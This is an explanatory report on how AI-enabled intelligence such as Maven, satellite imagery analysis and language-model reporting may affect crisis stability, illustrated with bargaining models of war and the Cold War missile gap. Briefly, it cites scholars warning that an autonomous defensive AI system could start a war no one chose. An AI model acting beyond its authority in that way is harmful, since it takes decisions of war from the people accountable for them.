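# Whether AI-Enabled Intelligence Makes Relations Between States More or Less Stable

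## What does stability mean, and what does AI add to intelligence?

States gather intelligence to learn what forces their rivals have, where those forces are and what their leaders intend to do with them. Over the past decade, the United States, China and other countries have begun to use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data, for parts of this work. More recently, they have also begun to use large language models, which read and write text. Intelligence is AI-enabled when such software helps to collect or analyze information about other states, or to give warning about them. Scholars and officials disagree about how this affects relations between states. Some expect fewer surprise attacks and fewer wars that begin because one side misreads the other. Others expect that states will be more tempted to strike first if they see more, decide faster and trust the software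 too much.

Both camps could be right about different cases. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes both dangers. A state that knows little about its surroundings may fear a threat so much that it attacks first, while one that knows a great deal may grow confident of victory and seek conflict. The effect on stability therefore depends largely on what a state learns and whether it is true.

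### The vocabulary of stability

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain enough by attacking first to want to do so. It usually exists between two armies dug in behind minefields, but not between two air forces parked in the open within range of each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article mainly about nuclear forces, points out that war is still possible in a stable situation, provided someone chooses it deliberately and is not rushed into it by fear that the other side will strike first. Arms-race stability is a similar idea applied over a period of years, and means that neither side sees much to gain from building more weapons or much to fear from not building them. Britain and Germany lacked it before 1914, when each built battleships in response to the other's.

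A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. A state launches a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, well before Iraq could have built a bomb. Writers on stability often swap the two terms, but the difference matters for intelligence. A false warning of an imminent attack can set off a pre-emptive attack, while a preventive attack requires a forecast about the next several years.

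Strategic warning is notice that a state is preparing or deciding to attack, given early enough to act on. American officials gave their allies this kind of warning in November 2021, about three months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way or about to land. Radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft on 7 December 1941, a little under an hour before the first bombs fell, but the officer they telephoned mistook them for American planes.

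Misperception is a false belief about another state's strength or intentions, such as the belief of American commanders in the autumn of 1950 that China would stay out of the Korean War. Escalation is a move to more violence, a wider area or a more dangerous kind of weapon. India and Pakistan escalated briefly in February 2019, when a suicide bombing in Kashmir led to an Indian air strike inside Pakistan and then to a Pakistani air raid the next day. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its neighbours less safe, and they respond in kind. Intelligence can be such a step, because a country that buys radar to watch for an invasion across its border can also use it to aim missiles over that border.

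Most writing on AI and stability concerns nuclear weapons, particularly whether better sensors could find enough of a rival's missiles and submarines to make a disarming strike possible. This report leaves that question out and covers conventional war, the crises that precede it, and covert conflict such as sabotage.

### One photograph, from satellite to decision

Suppose a satellite passing over a border river photographs forty army trucks loaded with bridge sections. That picture must go through collection, processing, analysis and warning before it reaches anyone who can act on it, and software now has some part in every step.

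The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and flies America's spy satellites, is using AI to help collect intelligence. It has added more than 200 satellites in two years, and its director said in a speech that the fleet would outgrow what human operators can manage (Scolese, 2026, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World’s Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*; ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The agency is therefore using AI to plan which satellite photographs what, and running AI on the satellites themselves to recognise objects. It is also experimenting with software that turns a request in plain English into instructions for the system.

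A person or a machine then has to notice the trucks. This is the processing step, where machine learning has its longest record. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites this estimate. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, trains computer-vision models to find objects in satellite and drone pictures. A yellow box appears around each possible target on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label.

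The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses such imagery, expects the volume of data it receives to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Its director, Bredenkamp, told Congress in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026) that analysts already use Maven's detections to decide which pictures to examine first. Intercepted messages pose the same problem of volume. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects that tasks now taking days or weeks will go "much faster".

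Analysts try to work out why, for example, a row of trucks is in a particular place. Data fusion helps them by combining images of the trucks with radar images and intercepted radio traffic on the same map. The Maven Smart System, a platform built around software from the company Palantir, does this for the American military. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources, according to the CSIS account. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The platform has since added language models. A former Maven technology chief at the NGA said they process thousands of detections to find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, which is a very different task from detecting objects in images.

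Intelligence agencies also use AI to write reports. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, its deputy director said in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency plans assistants that draft key judgements and compare them with its analytic standards, though he said they would not think for the analysts. The NGA has gone further and issues some products that no human has worked on. These carry a standard notice so that commanders and the president know what they are reading, its then director explained in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

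To give warning, an analyst has to know whether forty bridging trucks at that river are unusual. The NGA's ASPEN programme, a five-year effort that began in May 2023, builds what intelligence officers call a pattern of life, a record of normal activity at a place that makes departures easier to spot. ASPEN is meant to anticipate events and warn of them, according to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the NGA's website. The trucks should prompt a warning if they arrive in January with field hospitals, but not if they come every September for an exercise.

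The last step is a decision by a political or military leader. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways AI could directly affect that decision. A defensive system could respond on its own, for instance to a cyberattack, and start a war that no one chose. Or a decision-support system could give leaders predictions and recommendations while they keep the final say. Erskine and Miller predict that more direct use of this kind is "imminent and inevitable". They say AI already contributes indirectly, through the intelligence that leaders receive.

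### What China's military has asked for

The evidence on China is less direct. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset themselves.

The requests cover nearly every stage that the photograph passed through. The PLA wanted software to strengthen weak sensor signals, track ships by fusing data from several sensors, and pick out submarines from sonar. It asked for rapid translation of Ukrainian documents, recognition of key leaders' voices in recordings, and automatic weekly and monthly reports. Several requests concerned forecasting, including the prediction of social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. In one request, the PLA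 asked for help for commanders planning a response to "major international and domestic events".

A request is evidence of what an army wants, and the small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest that these were for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced anything that the PLA adopted. They also withheld references to the individual documents, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their reading. Other evidence is consistent with theirs but limited. *Artificial Eyes* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA has designed systems that apply generative AI to intelligence work and has probably bought some. It also judges that the PLA is likely using models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek for intelligence, but this relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied one.

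According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in its officers. If it doubts their judgement, it may be slow to let them overrule the systems.

American evidence, by contrast, is plentiful, but most of it comes from agency heads who want budgets or from a company that sells the software. The Maven Smart System had a reported 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 users a year later. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems. Yet some of the people interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) questioned the system's early impact. Wide use is good evidence that analysts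 find a tool convenient, but weak evidence that their assessments of other states have become more accurate.

### Four changes that the debate runs together

"AI will make rivals transparent" can mean at least four things, and a state can have one without the others.

More coverage means that sensors watch more places more often. Satellites, drones and intercepts provide most of it, while AI steers them and helps put what they collect to use. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock but nobody ever looked at the footage, so coverage alone achieved little. The hope that no army can mass unseen for a surprise attack depends on coverage, as do proposals to monitor arms agreements and ceasefires by machine and to identify saboteurs. Those who fear that AI makes relations less stable also point to coverage, because an attacker can use a sensor that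 reveals an army's position to target that army. Sensors also become more attractive targets at the start of a war as a state depends on them more.

Faster processing shortens the time between the photograph and the report, but does not necessarily improve the report. Arguments about whether leaders will have more or less time to think in a crisis depend on speed, and the pace of the Maven-supported American strikes on Iran in 2026 is relevant to them.

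Wider access means that companies, journalists and weaker states can get intelligence that only a superpower's agencies once had. During the same war, MizarVision, a Shanghai company, posted satellite pictures of American ships and aircraft on social media. FlightGlobal reported that Iran later attacked a number of the sites shown, though this does not prove that Iran relied on the posts. A person in China's private defence industry told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that MizarVision applies AI to publicly available Western imagery and has no real-time access to American sources. Two American suppliers, Vantor and Planet Labs, denied selling to it. The Space Review reports that Washington imposed sanctions on MizarVision and other Chinese imagery firms. Wider access also raises the worry that public imagery could embarrass leaders in the middle of a crisis or help a third party join in.

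Machine judgement is the newest of the four, and the hardest to test. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal, calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" that American intelligence has adopted. Earlier tools helped analysts find and count things, such as trucks in a picture. A language model can also suggest why the trucks are there and what will happen next. An analyst can check the count by looking at the picture, but there is no similar way to check a claim that a government has decided to invade. By the time events confirm the claim, the warning is no longer useful.

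Scolese raised a version of this problem about the NRO's own systems, whose data fusion results cannot always be verified immediately and may rest on measurements that an adversary has deliberately obscured. Grossman and Goldman (2026) add in *From Data to Victory* that language models became so good at writing code partly because training examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check. Good data on war is much scarcer, and a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

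Two disputes are about machine judgement. The first is whether software can infer intentions as well as it counts weapons, and the second is what officials will do with a false but well-written report. The first question matters a great deal to the theory of why wars start, in which rivals hide both their strength and their resolve from each other, but cameras are much better at detecting strength than resolve.

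## In theory, does knowing more about a rival make war less likely?

It is puzzling that rational states fight wars, because they could agree beforehand to whatever settlement follows the fighting and avoid the loss of lives and money. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gave two main reasons why they don't. States have secrets and reasons to lie about them, and they cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Better intelligence might help with the secrets, but it does much less to make promises binding, and later models include several cases in which learning more about a rival makes war more likely.

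### The bargain that both sides prefer to war

Suppose that states A and B dispute a province worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side's losses from fighting would be 0.1 on the same scale. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers peace if it gets more than 0.5 of the province, and B prefers peace if it keeps more than 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, a span called the bargaining range. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so there is more room for a deal when war would be more destructive.

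Fearon's result requires three assumptions. Both sides must understand that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. The prize must be divisible, which looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city. Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another, as when Russia sold Alaska to the United States, though he accepts that nationalism has made territory harder to trade.

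Now suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A demands at least 0.7 and B concedes at most 0.6, so they cannot agree. If both learned that the true figure was 0.6, the range from 0.5 to 0.7 would reappear. The simplest argument that AI-enabled intelligence makes war less likely is therefore that if each side can count the other's forces accurately, their estimates should converge.

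It leaves open why the two governments did not share what they knew. In Fearon's account, a weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so nobody believes such claims. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

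Direct observation can convince a rival when such warnings fail. In September 1862 a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, refused repeated Confederate demands to surrender because its commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff. The Confederates then let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered without another battle. Lindsey (2015) uses this case in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* to show that armies can sometimes prove their strength while giving up almost nothing. A satellite gives a government a similar view of enemy forces without the enemy's permission.

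Wilder could not have learned how willing his opponents were to fight by counting their guns. Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but B cares so much about the province that war costs it only 0.02 of the province's value. B will then concede no more than a 0.62 share. If A thinks B's cost is 0.1 and demands 0.7, B will fight even though the two agree about military strength. Fearon proves that when A cannot learn B's costs, and A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

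Fearon also doubted that military secrets explain much of the disagreement about strength. If they did, leaders should sometimes conclude from a rival's stubbornness that the rival is stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear case of this in any crisis. He suggested that limits in how people reason about a complex war may matter more. If so, two general staffs could look at identical satellite pictures and still disagree about who would win.

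### Secrets that lose their value when told

In the first example, both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6. A's analysts, with the help of software, now find a flaw in B's air defences that raises A's true chance to 0.85. B is unaware of this and still puts A's chance at 0.6. A will not settle for less than 0.75, and B will not concede more than 0.7, so the discovery has left no deal that both would accept.

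If A could tell B about the flaw and keep the advantage, they could settle anywhere between 0.75 and 0.95. But B would repair its defences, A's chance of winning would fall back to 0.6, and A could then get no more than 0.7 in a settlement. A expects 0.75 from fighting, so it keeps quiet and attacks. If the flaw had raised A's chance only to 0.7, they could still have settled, because A would have needed only 0.6, which B was willing to give. No deal is possible once the hidden gain is larger than the combined costs of war, which here are 0.2.

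Fearon saw this problem in Japan's position in 1904. If Japan had revealed what it had learned from its superior intelligence about how to beat Russia, it would have made its own victory less likely. Fearon left the theory for others to work out, and Lindsey did so. In his model, both sides know the balance of forces and the costs of war, but only one knows how good its less obvious plan of attack is. That side can easily prove the truth to its rival, and if it does, the two settle peacefully. Under some conditions it still stays silent and fights, because an uninformed enemy may defend the wrong place.

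Weak states have this motive too, so war can follow when a state overestimates its rival. In 1943 the Allies led Germany to believe that a nonexistent army in the eastern Mediterranean was ready to invade Greece. Germany moved forces away from Sicily, where the Allies then landed. A state that overestimates its enemy should be more willing to concede, but Lindsey shows that it does not always concede enough to offset what the enemy gains from a badly placed defence.

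The effect therefore depends on who finds the flaw first. If B's own software had found it first, B would have fixed it and the bargaining range would have remained.

### When a better report raises the risk

In the examples so far, a state either knows a fact or does not. But most intelligence reports are only probably right, and there are several models of how such reports affect the risk of war. In most of them, one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the other accepts it or fights.

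In Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, A thinks its chance of winning could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, while B knows the true figure. A then receives one report, which is good or bad news, and good news is likelier the stronger A really is. With war costs of 0.1 each, Fey's formulas give these results:

| Report | A's demand | Risk of war | Risk in the same cases if A had received no report |
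|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Good news | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Bad news | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Fey stresses that war is more likely after bad news than with no news (a probability of 0.84 compared with 0.80), and proves that this happens whenever the combined costs of war are below a quarter of the prize. After bad news, A lowers its demand, but not by enough to offset the greater chance that B is strong and will refuse.

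The last column, calculated from the same formulas, suggests a different reading. When A receives a bad report, it usually is weak. Without the report, A would have demanded 0.90 in these cases and war would have followed 96 percent of the time, so the bad report lowered the risk. The good report raised the risk slightly by encouraging A to demand more. The two reports are equally likely, and on average they cut the risk from 0.80 to about 0.76. Fey's result gives good reason to expect that some reports will come just before wars, but that is a poor reason to avoid collecting them.

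A chapter by Allan Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen in Balsgaard's *Arms Races and War* (2016) is harder to answer, because it adds up the risk of war over every report A might receive. In the chapter's model, A knows its chance of winning but not whether B's cost of war is low, medium or high. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 and its own cost is 0.1, while B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.15 or 0.3. With no report, A makes the safe demand of 0.7, which every type of B accepts, so there is no war.

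If A has an intelligence service that identifies B's cost correctly 70 percent of the time, A demands 0.9 whenever the service reports that B's cost is high. When that report is wrong, B fights, so the overall risk of war rises from zero to 15 percent. At 90 percent accuracy the risk is 5 percent, and it returns to zero only when the service is never wrong. A is acting rationally in accepting some wars, because the larger demands gain it more on average.

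This result depends on A having been cautious to begin with. If A would have gambled anyway, better reports can lower the risk of war, though Balsgaard and Jensen show that it may still rise at some points as reports improve. They also explain why an earlier model by William Reed (2003) implied that greater precision always reduces the risk. Reed narrowed the spread of a state's beliefs about its rival while holding the average fixed. A real report usually moves the average as well, and the state changes its demand in response.

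In a model by Arena and Wolford (2012), which Fey summarises, a state chooses how to divide its effort between weapons and intelligence. It may rationally gather intelligence even though the resulting report could make war more likely.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength, through secret exercises or weapons tests, without its rival knowing whether it has. The risk of war in the model is highest when this learning is moderately expensive. Suppose the state's chance of winning is between 0.35 and 0.65 and war again costs each side 0.1. By the paper's formulas, the risk is one third when tests are cheap. It rises to about 43 percent as the price of a test approaches 3.75 percent of the prize. Above that price the risk is zero, because the state never tests and accepts the offer it gets. If AI made realistic simulations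 of a war cheaper, the model would predict more war where simulations had been too expensive to use, and less where they had been expensive but still used.

A rival can also respond to better intelligence by hiding more. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and can invest in arms before they bargain. Each chooses to keep the other uncertain about exactly how much it has, although this risks war. Lindsey notes that the states in this model would stay at peace if they could reveal their forces perfectly. The essay *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* extends the point to software that forecasts what other states will do. States have reason to defeat such forecasts, and military strength and the costs of war are easy to misrepresent, so better prediction won't necessarily leave fewer secrets. The essay does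 not show that hiding will keep pace with prediction, but it gives good reason to think it might.

Some uncertainty may even help prevent war. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who found that states tend to stay out of wars whose outcome they cannot foresee, partly because other countries might join in. A forecast that removed this uncertainty could make states somewhat more willing to fight.

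The bargaining models also assume that leaders know what their agencies know and trust it to the right degree. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often overestimate the precision of their information, which can make war more likely. Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, a preliminary draft, models a leader whose intelligence agency is keener on war than the leader is. The agency reports that the country's forces are strong when they are middling, the leader demands too much, and war follows even though the leader knows everything about the rival. Davis assumes for simplicity that the rival knows the true strength of those forces better than the leader does, which would be unusual.

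### The dispute over mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If he was right, a tool that brought both sides to the same estimate would prevent most wars.

Fey and Ramsay think this explanation is wrong or at least badly incomplete. In 2007 they argued that mutual optimism, where both sides expect to do well out of a war, could not lead rational leaders to fight knowingly. If leader A sees that leader B is also willing to fight, A should suspect that B knows something A does not, and become less confident of doing well. The argument draws on the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" about a probability.

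Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this conclusion depended on assuming that war requires both sides' consent. They showed that in ordinary crisis bargaining, where either side can attack alone, mutual optimism can cause war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay have also studied the case in which either side can start a war. They conclude that mutual optimism is never necessary for war and sometimes not sufficient, and that wars can begin when both sides are pessimistic.

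In Fey's model without reports, for example, A's chance of winning might be anything from 0 to 1, so its average estimate is 0.5. Suppose the true figure, which B knows, is 0.55. B then puts its own chance at 0.45. The two estimates add up to less than 1, so each side is slightly more pessimistic about its own chances than the other's estimate implies. A still demands 0.9, because that demand has the best expected outcome for A, given how little it knows. B would keep only 0.1 by accepting and expects 0.35 from war, so it fights.

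The two camps disagree more about whether to call the cause of war "optimism" than about how wars start. The example matters for intelligence because A's average estimate was nearly right, and correcting it to 0.55 without reducing A's uncertainty would not have prevented the war. A needed to know how far the truth might be from that average.

### The advantage of striking first

So far A's chance of winning has been the same whoever starts the war. Suppose instead that it is f if A attacks first and s if B does. A keeps the peace only if its share is at least f minus its costs. B's chance of winning if it attacks first is 1 − s, so B keeps the peace only if A's share is no more than s plus B's costs. Both conditions can hold only if f − s, the first-mover gap, is no larger than the two sides' combined costs.

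If war costs each side 0.1, a peaceful split can hold only if A's chance of winning is at most 0.2 higher when it strikes first than when B does. Suppose A's chance is 0.7 when it strikes first and 0.4 when B does, a gap of 0.3. A needs a share of at least 0.6 and B will allow it at most 0.5, so no peaceful split is safe from attack. Now suppose both sides acquire good warning systems and can disperse their aircraft before an attack lands. A's chances become 0.62 and 0.48, the gap shrinks to 0.14, and any share for A from 0.52 to 0.58 will keep the peace.

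This requires both warning systems. B's lowers f, because A can no longer catch B unprepared, and A's raises s. Either change alone would leave a gap of 0.22, which is still too wide. Intelligence can also widen the gap. If A used better sensors to locate B's dispersed aircraft, and f rose from 0.62 to 0.75, the gap would grow to 0.27 and the range would close again.

Fearon did not think that a first-strike advantage on its own explains many wars. He found no evidence that leaders believed one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached, even in July 1914, when many of them had extreme views about the value of striking first. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous.

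Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, show that fear of a surprise attack can matter even when both sides are extremely well informed. In their model, which has no bargaining, two groups choose between peace and attack in each period, and a group that expects an attack always does better to attack as well. For example, lasting peace might be worth 10 to each group, a successful surprise attack 9, a war that both start at once 5, and being caught by surprise 2. If both groups know these numbers, and know that the other knows them, peace is possible because lasting peace is worth more to each than a successful surprise attack.

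If each group instead has its own private estimate of what peace is worth, with a tiny error, it must consider that the other's estimate may be a little lower and may lead the other to attack. Peace then holds only if a group loses more by attacking a peaceful neighbour than it saves by not being caught off guard. Here it loses 10 − 9 = 1 and saves 5 − 2 = 3, so the groups fight, even as the errors shrink towards zero. If warning raised the value of being attacked first from 2 to 4.5, the saving would fall to 0.5 and peace would hold.

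Two governments with excellent but separate AI systems could be in this position. Each would have accurate information, but neither could be sure what the other knew. Publishing some of the evidence, or collecting it jointly, might do more for stability than making either system more precise.

### Promises that better information cannot secure

Fearon treats the incentive to strike first as a commitment problem. Even if both sides know every number in the example, they may be unable to promise credibly not to attack. The same problem explains preventive war.

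Suppose A and B dispute a province that yields 1 in each of two years. A is growing stronger, and its chance of winning a war is 0.3 this year and 0.9 next year. War again costs each side 0.1, and whoever wins a war this year keeps the province for both years. If B attacks now, it expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, the most A can offer is this year's whole yield, worth 1. Next year B would expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so A could take everything. Waiting therefore gives B at most 1, so it attacks now.

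If B received 0.7 each year, it would end up with 1.4 and A with 0.6, which is better for both than the 1.3 and 0.5 they expect from war. But both know that A will have no reason to keep handing over 0.7 once it is strong, so B would attack even with perfect intelligence about A. If B would otherwise have missed A's growth, better intelligence would cause the war.

Similar fears arise over territory that makes its holder more powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

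Information can help prevent war when a shift in power results from a choice that a rival could detect. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment rather than from economic growth beyond anyone's control. In their model, when such investment is perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and there is no war. If a state might be able to arm in secret, it may be tempted to do so and reveal its new weapons only once it has them. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

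Surveillance can therefore remove one source of preventive war. But watching a rival's weapons closely may also reveal how to destroy them, a trade-off that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled for arms control. In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency keeps the peace by discouraging arms build-ups, which works only if a state tempted to build expects its rival to notice in time to act.

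## Did spy satellites make the Cold War safer?

In the late 1950s the United States could not see whether the Soviet Union was building a large missile force, and it came to fear a force that did not exist. Satellites helped correct the mistake about a year after the first successful one. This episode is the closest precedent for the hope that AI-enabled intelligence will calm relations between rivals.

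### The missile gap

After 1945, the United States knew so little about the Soviet Union that the newest available maps of some regions dated from Tsarist times (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023, *Cold War in Space*). The KGB caught most of the agents the United States sent in. The Air Force floated 516 camera balloons over the country, but only 34 produced useful photographs. Some officers and commentators, including Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's bombers, argued for a preventive war while the Soviet Union was still weak.

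Muszyński-Sulima argues that satellites made the rivalry more stable by ending this ignorance. But satellites did not restrain LeMay, since American policy had formally rejected preventive war by early 1955, more than five years before a satellite photographed Soviet territory.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, in a joint estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), American intelligence agencies expected the first ten Soviet missiles by mid-1959 at the latest, 100 about a year after that, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. Khrushchev encouraged such fears by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Americans began to speak of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

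A CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, sets the forecasts of February 1960 beside the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Middle of | Actual Soviet launchers | Forecast by the US Air Force | Forecast by the US agencies jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

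Analysts had watched the Soviet Union keep testing its first ICBM and assumed that it would build many, but the missile was too unwieldy, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one. Self-interest also played a part. In August 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, predicted 700 missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200.

In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. This did not settle the argument, because the Air Force could reply that the missiles were somewhere nobody had looked. Only photographs of almost every possible site would refute that claim. U-2 spy planes had covered just part of the Soviet Union when Soviet air defences shot one down on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights and wrecked a summit in Paris.

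That August, after more than a dozen failed attempts, a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned a capsule of film from orbit. It held more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, since published by the U.S. State Department. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

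Other intelligence besides Corona contributed to this. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported in the spring that Khrushchev was bluffing, and analysts had learned that a second type of missile was on its way. The new evidence did not convince everyone. The head of Air Force intelligence still believed that there were about 50 launchers and would be about 250 by mid-1963. This supports Fearon's suspicion that two staffs can look at the same evidence and still disagree.

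Better intelligence also confirmed some bad news. The September estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. Although the United States now clearly had more ICBMs, President Kennedy continued to speed up the American build-up.

### From trespass to treaty right

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Khrushchev refused. As Muszyński-Sulima explains, Soviet spies already had good access to American society, so he had much less to gain. Two years later Sputnik passed over the United States without permission, and the Soviet Union could hardly insist afterwards that satellites needed consent to cross a border.

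In the early 1960s, Soviet diplomats demanded a ban on spying from space. They dropped the demand in 1963, a year after the first Soviet photographic satellites flew, and Moscow then tolerated the American ones.

The two governments turned this tolerance into law in 1972, in the treaty limiting missile defences and the interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each side would use its "national technical means of verification" to check the other's compliance, a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede them by deliberate concealment. The vague wording was useful to the US government, which did not publicly admit until 1978 that it had photographic satellites.

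A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but it can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers. Each side also pledged not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, but the Soviet Union resumed tests of a satellite-killing weapon in 1976. Later American–Russian nuclear treaties, the last of which expired in February 2026, included similar pledges.

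Without satellites, the superpowers would have had to check each other's weapons with inspectors on the ground, which the Soviet Union had long refused to allow, or take each other's word. Satellites also replaced spy planes with a less dangerous way of spying, because they put no pilot at risk and, after Sputnik, broke no accepted rule.

### The announcement of October 1961

The United States made its discovery public. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia, that Kennedy and the State Department had approved, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that the speech was the culmination of an effort to make it known that the United States was ahead. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said one purpose was to influence Moscow in the dispute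 over Western access to Berlin.

Khrushchev knew how few ICBMs he had, but until then he could hope that the Americans did not. Some historians link the loss of this bluff to his 1962 decision to put missiles in Cuba. He was short of ICBMs but had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from there. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the deployment as a "quick solution" to growing strategic inferiority, as well as a way to protect Cuba from another American invasion.

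If that is right, accurate intelligence helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, though the exposure of Soviet weakness was probably one cause among several. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing a history by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali that draws on KGB records, mentions other motives: the triumph of the Cuban revolution, Khrushchev's contempt for Kennedy and "a certain recklessness". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Khrushchev had decided that Kennedy was weak after the failed Bay of Pigs landing and the Vienna summit, both before Gilpatric's speech.

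Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with exposing Khrushchev's deception just as the Berlin crisis was coming to a head. The same disclosure could have made him more cautious over Berlin in 1961 and more willing to gamble on Cuba in 1962. The decision to publicise the finding is partly responsible, since Kennedy could have acted on it without announcing it.

Khrushchev knew that American spy planes watched Cuba and sent missiles there anyway. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the head of his rocket forces had assured him that the missiles could pass for palm trees. A U-2 photographed them in October 1962, before most were ready to fire, and the two governments settled the crisis partly through secret diplomacy. Surveillance gave Kennedy time to respond, but it did not deter Khrushchev, because he expected the missiles to go undetected.

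Satellites also had offensive uses. According to the Space Policy Institute (2024), the historian Aaron Bateman has used declassified documents to study how reconnaissance supported more flexible American plans for conventional and nuclear strikes late in the Cold War. Soviet planners who knew this had less reason to find the satellites reassuring.

### Sixty years of disputes

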